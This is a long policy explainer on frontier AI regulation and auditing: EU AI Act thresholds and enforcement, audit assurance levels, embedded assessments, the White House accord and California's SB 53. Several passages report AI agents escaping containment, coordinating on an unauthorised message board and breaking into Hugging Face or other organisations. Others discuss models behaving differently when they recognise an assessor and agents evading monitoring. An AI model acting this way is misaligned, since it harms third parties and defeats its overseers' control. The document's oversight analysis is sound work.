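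Without the synthetic text, the estimate would be 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Pellworth would not have to notify anyone at first, though it would still have to monitor its compute use. If managers decided on July 10 to add two trillion tokens of ordinary text, the expected total would rise to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notice would be due by July 24, even if the model would not cross the threshold for several more weeks.

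An estimate may be off by up to 30 percent if it is the company's best judgement. A company that honestly estimated Pellworth's original plan at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be within that margin and could start training without notifying. The allowance is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the threshold imprecise for models just above it. The company must document its assumptions, so an official could later check whether it had chosen the lowest figure it could defend.

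The rule on synthetic text partly addresses the problem of distillation. Training the 20-billion-parameter model described earlier takes only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but generating its three trillion tokens of training text takes another 3 × 10^24. If Pellworth generated ten times as much text and kept the best tenth, generating the text alone would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. More careful selection can therefore bring a small model into the upper tier.

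Splitting up a training run would not help Pellworth either. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts counts as work on the same model, whether before or after release.

The notice can be very short. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the company arrived at that figure. Under the American proposal, companies would also have had to provide information about security, the model's weights and test results. EU officials get most of that information later, through the duties for upper-tier models.

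Checking the figure is harder than reporting it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs. Before officials can verify an undeclared run, they have to find out that it exists. A company that fails to notify can be fined, and the Commission can itself place the model in the upper tier.

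### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the upper tier despite the compute used. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. Promising good safeguards won't help, because under the guidelines a risk that needs safeguards still exists.

Pellworth might have a good case for its smaller model. The Commission regards "most advanced" as a moving standard and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. At 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the model barely exceeds it and used about a ninth of the compute of Pellworth's flagship. If it also scores well below the leading models, Pellworth can argue that the presumption is wrong.

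Pellworth must follow the upper tier's rules while it waits for the Commission's decision, and the guidelines set no deadline for that decision. A small developer might therefore have to set up most of its risk management before it learns that it didn't need to. If the Commission accepts Pellworth's argument, the extra duties end then, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

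The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Act's criteria for designation include the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Commission could use this power to designate a model that matches the leading ones with a fraction of their compute. The power would not cover Pellworth's virus model, because it applies only to general-purpose models, and the upper tier has no equivalent of the biological threshold in Biden's order.

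### When someone else modifies the model

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

For Pellworth's flagship, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $46 million of chip time at $2 per chip-hour. A customer that used this much would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties of the upper tier. If the customer neither knew nor could estimate how much compute Pellworth had used, the limit would fall to a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about $4.7 million of chip time. Customers therefore have a good reason to ask Pellworth for the figure.

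The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach these limits. It wanted to avoid treating every firm that adapts a model as a developer, because that would put heavy duties on many small businesses. But a dangerous change can fall below the limit. In the earlier example, training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes 10^23 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the limit for Pellworth's flagship.

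The guidelines justify the one-third test partly on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that Pellworth should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, so before publishing its model's weights, it would have to consider what the model could do once someone removed its safeguards.

### What the Code of Practice requires

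The Act's duties for the upper tier are broad, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

A signatory must have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and promptly sends an interim version. Release does not require the AI Office's approval, and with that delay the public could be using Pellworth's model for three weeks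 before officials have the full report.

Signatories must keep the records behind their safety work for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does.

The Code requires tests by qualified, independent outsiders as well as the company's own. A company can skip the outside tests only if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searches early and still can't find a suitable evaluator. For this search, the Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days.

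The second exception may matter a good deal at first. In its guidelines, the Commission describes the field of outside evaluators as still developing, with methods that may be inconsistent, and promises to take this into account in enforcement. Without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could delay a carefully prepared release. But a company is also more likely to find no evaluator if it offers poor access or unattractive terms, so the AI Office would need to examine what the company offered as well as whether it found anyone.

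Small and mid-sized companies may write less detailed model reports and ask the AI Office for help. Pellworth counts as a small mid-cap, so it could do both. It must still assess the same risks as larger companies, which probably costs more than writing the report.

Some of the Code's language is vague enough to need interpretation. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines a commitment that requires companies to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The study offers a checklist because it finds that this commitment needs clarification most. At Pellworth, where the head of safety signs off the weapons test, such a checklist might show that nobody else reviews that decision.

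### Who signed the Code

The companies that had signed the Code by August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to a PPC Land report that summer, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The guidelines suggest comparing its measures with those in the Code. They also say that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it has carried out.

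Signing the Code gives a company an agreed way to explain to the regulator how it complies, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards, once they exist, will create that presumption.

### The ageing threshold

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, and models have grown a great deal since. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

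France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review, but not work on the criteria for systemic risk.

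By April, Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it. July's Digital Omnibus did not change the notification procedure, and the threshold was still 10^25 in early December.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt Pellworth's smaller model and many others like it from automatic notification. It would also exempt a model that reached a dangerous level through better algorithms instead of more compute, so the Commission would have to find and designate that model itself. The present rule requires the company to notify the Commission and then argue for an exemption. This is safer for the public as long as the Commission has enough staff to answer these arguments quickly.

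### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the guidelines mention no lower maximum for smaller companies. Pellworth, with turnover of €100 million, could be fined up to €15 million, five times its maximum for breaches over the hiring tool.

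The public can see little of the notification system. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it sets no date for the first list and protects trade secrets. It doesn't require the Commission to publish the notifications. If a model is missing from the list, outsiders can't easily tell whether its provider failed to notify, persuaded the Commission that the model belonged in the lower tier, or is still training it.

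The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier had to answer additional questions about their duties in that tier. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, though the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

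OpenAI drew particular attention because of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the Office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

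Bloomberg then reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had not announced a formal investigation.

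Four months is a short time for a new regulator to reach this stage, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within the EU of both the pace of enforcement and its resources. The AI Office has also set up a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could report incidents inside companies that neither a notification nor a published list would reveal.

### Does the Act cover a model during testing?

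Lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company for the break-ins, because both happened during testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the EU market. On this reading, a developer would not breach the Act if its unreleased model broke into another company's computers, although laws against hacking would still apply.

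The Commission can point to other parts of the Act, which require providers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life. The guidelines say that life begins with the main pre-training run. The notification duty also applies before release, often before training starts. It would be odd if Pellworth had to tell officials about a planned run in March but had no obligations over what the model did in the autumn. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

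How well this works probably depends on the model. If it was already on sale in the EU, further tests are part of a regulated product's lifecycle, so the research exclusion helps the company much less. If the company released it later, the Commission can argue that the duty covered the earlier tests too. That argument is weakest if the company never intended to release the model.

An unreleased model may fall under the Act if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells, because the guidelines treat such use as placing the model on the market. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for Pellworth's commercial products might count, while one that Pellworth only runs in experiments would not.

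The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could cite this limit because Hugging Face is a real company, but the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory. A court might not apply it to an agent that reached the real world by accident after escaping from a simulated environment.

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. She said so on October 9, the same day the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel can advise on the technical causes, but if either company contests a fine, the EU's courts will have to decide what the research exclusion covers.

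## Voluntary audits of leading AI developers

A developer can invite outsiders to examine its models and working practices without waiting for a court to decide what the AI Act covers, and a few have done so. In 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September six companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors. Because these arrangements are voluntary, the company has a large say in who examines it, what they see and what the public learns.

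### How an audit proceeds

Pellworth and its auditor first have to agree on which models, risks and parts of the company the audit will cover. If they draw this scope too narrowly, a correct finding can mislead. Suppose the auditor examines only Pellworth's public chatbot and finds its safeguards sound, while Pellworth's engineers use an unfiltered version of the same model that has permission to change code on the company's servers. Anyone who reads the finding as a verdict on the whole company will be wrong, because the audit did not cover the engineers' version.

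Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and recommend auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They want auditors to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The auditor also needs criteria, which in a compliance audit come from the safety framework. The auditor can apply the framework as written or break it down into specific controls. Pellworth's promise to test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon could become four controls: the test exists, staff ran it on the version the company released, they finished before the release, and the head of safety signed the results. An auditor who doesn't break the promise down might mark all of it as met after seeing a single test report.

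The auditor may then read policies and organisation charts, followed by internal reports and logs, and may also interview staff and inspect the models and the systems around them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do.

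To protect the company's secrets, the auditor can work on company premises or on a monitored laptop that the company supplies. The test environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, because the company could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

An auditor can test a claim by checking the company's own work or by trying a different method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, calls the first confirmation and the second robustness. To confirm Pellworth's result, the auditor would ask the model the same forty multiple-choice questions again. A robustness test might measure whether novices plan laboratory work better with the model's help. To test for dangerous abilities, the auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards, as in the government's tests.

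The auditor then drafts the findings and lets the company correct factual errors, but keeps control of the conclusions. If Pellworth has broken its own rules, it must decide whether to carry on as planned or delay certain actions, such as its next release, until it has fixed the most important breaches or all of them. The company's board and senior managers usually get the full report. The public may get a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that an audit took place, or nothing.

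### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood and colleagues examine compliance audits of safety frameworks in detail. They call these audits "reviews" because "audit" usually implies a more formal process.

They expect such audits to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. Studies outside AI have found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. The same effects are plausible at AI companies. Evidence that competitors keep their promises could also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

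The main security worry is that an auditor will leak or exploit what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's stored data. The count covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how often auditors cause such incidents. Companies can reduce the risk by recording which files auditors open, limiting each auditor's access to what their job requires, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. Security audits can also uncover weaknesses. Anthropic already holds an outside certification for information security.

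Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of the audit:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily practice, models and technical systems |
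| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
| What the public learns | That the audit took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any plans | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

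The minimalist audit would not reveal that Pellworth's testers had tested the wrong version. An accountant would read the framework and confirm from the organisation chart that Pellworth has a head of safety, but would not look at the log or talk to the testers. Pellworth could still announce that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance. In the more ambitious audit, the auditor would interview staff and read internal reports, and would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

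A yearly audit may also come too late for a company that releases several models a year. Homewood and colleagues discuss audits triggered by a particular event, such as a release. These would suit Pellworth's promise better, since the company makes it again for each model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. The levels would help readers tell whether "the auditor found no problems" means that one person tested a model for three weeks or that a team watched the company for three years. An auditor could also find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

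| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
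| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Also some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use and interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
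| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and would probably accept Pellworth's claim that it tested the version it released. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of Pellworth's own tests and uses a statistical signature to check that the model under audit is the one customers use. Either step could expose the mix-up. But an auditor who samples some systems has to assume the others are similar.

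Level 3 removes that assumption by giving the auditor authority to examine anything. It also relies on compute accounting, which means tracking what a company's chips are used for. Suppose Pellworth rents 32,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months, and its records account for only 70 percent of the computing done over that period. The remaining 30 percent is enough for another run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU's notification threshold, and the auditor would want to know what it was used for.

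At level 4, auditors assume the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do it. They might take apart sample chips to look for tampering and pay rewards to employees who report missing computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need audits at this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. Ordinary practice was far behind as of December 2025, when most outside evaluators had no more access than any paying customer.

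Brundage and colleagues admit that their cost estimates are rough. For a company like Pellworth, even $1 million is less than one percent of the $140 million it spends on chip time for its flagship model. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than funding the audits.

An audit can also become outdated quickly. If Pellworth switches off a filter or gives its chatbot access to the web, last month's conclusion may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, checking each release or serious incident when it occurs, and monitoring a model's behaviour automatically.

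The rules on independence become stricter at each level. A level 1 auditor only has to make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At level 2, people must wait before moving between the auditor and the company, and the auditor can't depend on one client for most of its revenue. Only level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Experiments in other industries have tested how much it matters who pays.

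Some of the paper's co-authors would benefit from more auditing because they work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. They also know better than most what evaluators can achieve in three weeks, so their caution about the lower levels deserves some weight.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Most outside testers query a model over the internet. They can learn how it responds, but not whether the developer would notice misbehavior by its own AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access like that of employees doing similar work. Governments already send inspectors into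 nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

Suppose Pellworth's agents write code overnight, and a monitoring program flags suspicious actions for staff to review. An embedded assessor can have an agent try to copy a file of passwords, see whether the program flags it, and then check whether anyone reads the flag the next morning. An outside assessor could test the program only if Pellworth supplied a copy, and would not discover that flags were going unread because the employee responsible was away.

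Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to start with three subjects:

- whether monitoring covers the important things agents do, and whether staff act on its warnings;
- which restrictions apply to agents, and whether agents can get around them;
- whether models deceive people or cheat on tasks at any stage of their development, and whether current methods of preventing this will work on more capable models.

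The company should give the assessors any further information they ask for unless it states a specific reason to refuse. Ideally the assessors would stay permanently, because an assessor who leaves after a month can't check whether the company's fixes worked. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not those that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would tell readers if a removal affected their conclusions. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

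When assessors work on site, the most sensitive material never has to leave the building, but an assessor who sits among the staff will overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Companies can vet assessors, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take home. An embedded assessment also takes up staff time, and a company may fear that an assessor will find something that leads to a lawsuit.

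### METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at level 1.

In March 2026 METR tried the first embedded assessment. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This suggests that there were more to find, since METR examined only part of the monitoring.

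METR carried out its second embedded assessment after the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating what the AI agents involved had done. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the break-in.

But the investigators could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The volume of material also forced them to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their detailed findings may therefore be less exact than their numbers make them look. Six days is too short for even a level 1 audit by the standards of Brundage and colleagues, and the investigation began only after the harm. Assessors who already knew OpenAI's systems could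 have started sooner and might have noticed the weak containment beforehand.

Neither assessment was a compliance audit of a whole safety framework.

### Promises of wider access, and their critics

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies were slowing down, and said that Anthropic would host them whether or not others did. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

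Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive", because an auditor who has a desk and a badge and joins the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what counts as sensitive.

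Chiodo audits AI companies and Edwards directs a consultancy, so neither is a complete outsider to the business. Their worry that assessors will become friends with company staff is still reasonable, and it gets stronger the longer an assessor stays. Charnock and colleagues consider long stays ideal. Waiting periods before an assessor can take a job at the company would address one motive for leniency, but assessors might still be lenient towards colleagues they like.

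Chiodo also thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. By that standard, one METR employee could audit very little of Anthropic. But that employee found real flaws, so a small team can be useful as long as readers know how little it covered.

Models may behave differently with an assessor. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. When the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but an embedded assessor who uses an employee's account might still see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

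Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, added that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones don't. Chiodo proposed sampling what models do when they don't suspect a test. Steinhardt replied that random samples don't help auditors anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. A company could use samples to see how a model normally behaves and designed tests to look for rarer dangers.

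### What the companies' frameworks promise

A chief executive can easily withdraw a promise made in an essay, so it matters whether companies have also written outside checks into their safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored companies' commitments on external review, giving 90 percent to G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, 75 percent to Anthropic and 50 percent to OpenAI. The order fits what the companies had promised by then, as G42 and Anthropic had committed to commissioning compliance reviews of their frameworks, and OpenAI to outside audits of its security controls.

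The frameworks were weaker on checks inside the company. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Across all the governance criteria, the median was 20 percent, though a company that copied the best practice on each would have scored 75 percent. AI companies could close much of this gap by adopting internal auditors and risk officers, which other industries have long had.

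These scores cover only written commitments, so a company could score 90 percent without ever being audited, or score zero despite hosting METR for a month if its framework didn't mention it. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to mean AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

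The accord is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
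2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that repairs happen.

The outside auditor's task goes beyond a compliance audit, but the company chooses the controls. If Pellworth signed the accord and its only control against misuse were a filter for twenty forbidden words, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter blocked all twenty.

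The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and "almost like a constitution, in a way" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

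The companies set their first deadlines in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December 31 each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

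The auditor may start a month before the company has any standards to audit against. An auditor who starts on December 31 would also have only a month before the board meets, which is enough for a level 1 audit at best. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could meet its December deadline just by signing a contract.

The accord also doesn't say who may conduct the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define a qualified assessor, explain what independence requires or set rules for conflicts of interest. One company might hire a large team of specialists with no other ties to it, while another hires the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the same promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent checks on the quality of audits, and reports that state clearly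 what the auditor left out.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited firms. But the gap in the accord is real, and Brundage and colleagues had proposed similar remedies in January, including an accreditation programme and an oversight body for auditors, like the one that supervises American accounting firms. Legislators have also proposed that the state assign the evaluators. In September Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but had not specified who would sit on it.

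Stricter standards would raise the price of an audit, and Desai warns against a process that smaller developers can't afford. The six signatories could easily pay for an audit, but even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost a company with annual sales of €2 million more than a tenth of that amount.

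## California's disclosure law and its register of auditors

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not require outside audits of their compliance. In 2024, the legislature passed a bill requiring yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires disclosure and incident reports instead. Two more laws, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, set rules for auditors but do not require companies to hire them. Three months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, legislators introduced much stricter bills.

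### The audit duty that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Pellworth's flagship, with $140 million of chip time, would have been covered once later training took it past 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have had to test such models, be able to shut them down promptly and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have started the audits in 2028.

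Newsom objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection has some merit, since the bill would have covered Pellworth's flagship even if customers used it only for low-risk tasks. But the objection was about which models to cover, not about audits, and the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

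Politics explains more of the decision to drop mandatory audits. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes them as "politically rejected". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. In the summer of 2025, the bill still required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. Companies would have had more than four years to prepare, which should have been enough if time was all they wanted.

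There was also a respectable argument for starting with disclosure. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended what they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Under a disclosure law, companies design and publish their own safety practices and officials check what they can, which is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later.

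### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. The law targets catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

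Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of a model, normally every three months.

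The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Pellworth, with a turnover of €100 million, is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must report incidents but doesn't face this penalty for failing to report them.

If Pellworth's revenue grew to $600 million, its promise to test each new model before release would become legally binding, and testing the wrong version would break the law, but its promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would bind it no more than before. Someone would still have to discover that Pellworth had tested the wrong version. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that a large developer must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the company can truthfully answer that none did.

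The public sees only part of this information, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from the state's public records law, according to the CalMatters bill page. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, but so few companies train models this large that readers may often be able to guess which company is involved.

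The Reason Foundation praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Stanford Law School objects that it only requires companies to disclose their intentions. If disclosure is supposed to supply evidence for later rules, the most useful evidence should come from incidents such as the very large one in July 2026.

### Did the break-in at Hugging Face have to be reported?

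In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether this attack, or any other incident of the past year, met SB 53's reporting threshold. Much of what is known about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

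The doubt comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

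The break-in looks like a loss of control, but it injured nobody, so neither the third part nor the first applies. The second would apply only if the harm to one company's computers amounted to a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The remaining question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. They used an unauthorised message board and escaped their isolation, which could count. OpenAI could reply that the agents only exploited weak containment, or that they did so during an evaluation. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, which weakens the second reply. But a lawyer could argue either side, and a company with 15 days to decide whether to report itself will be tempted by the narrower reading of deception.

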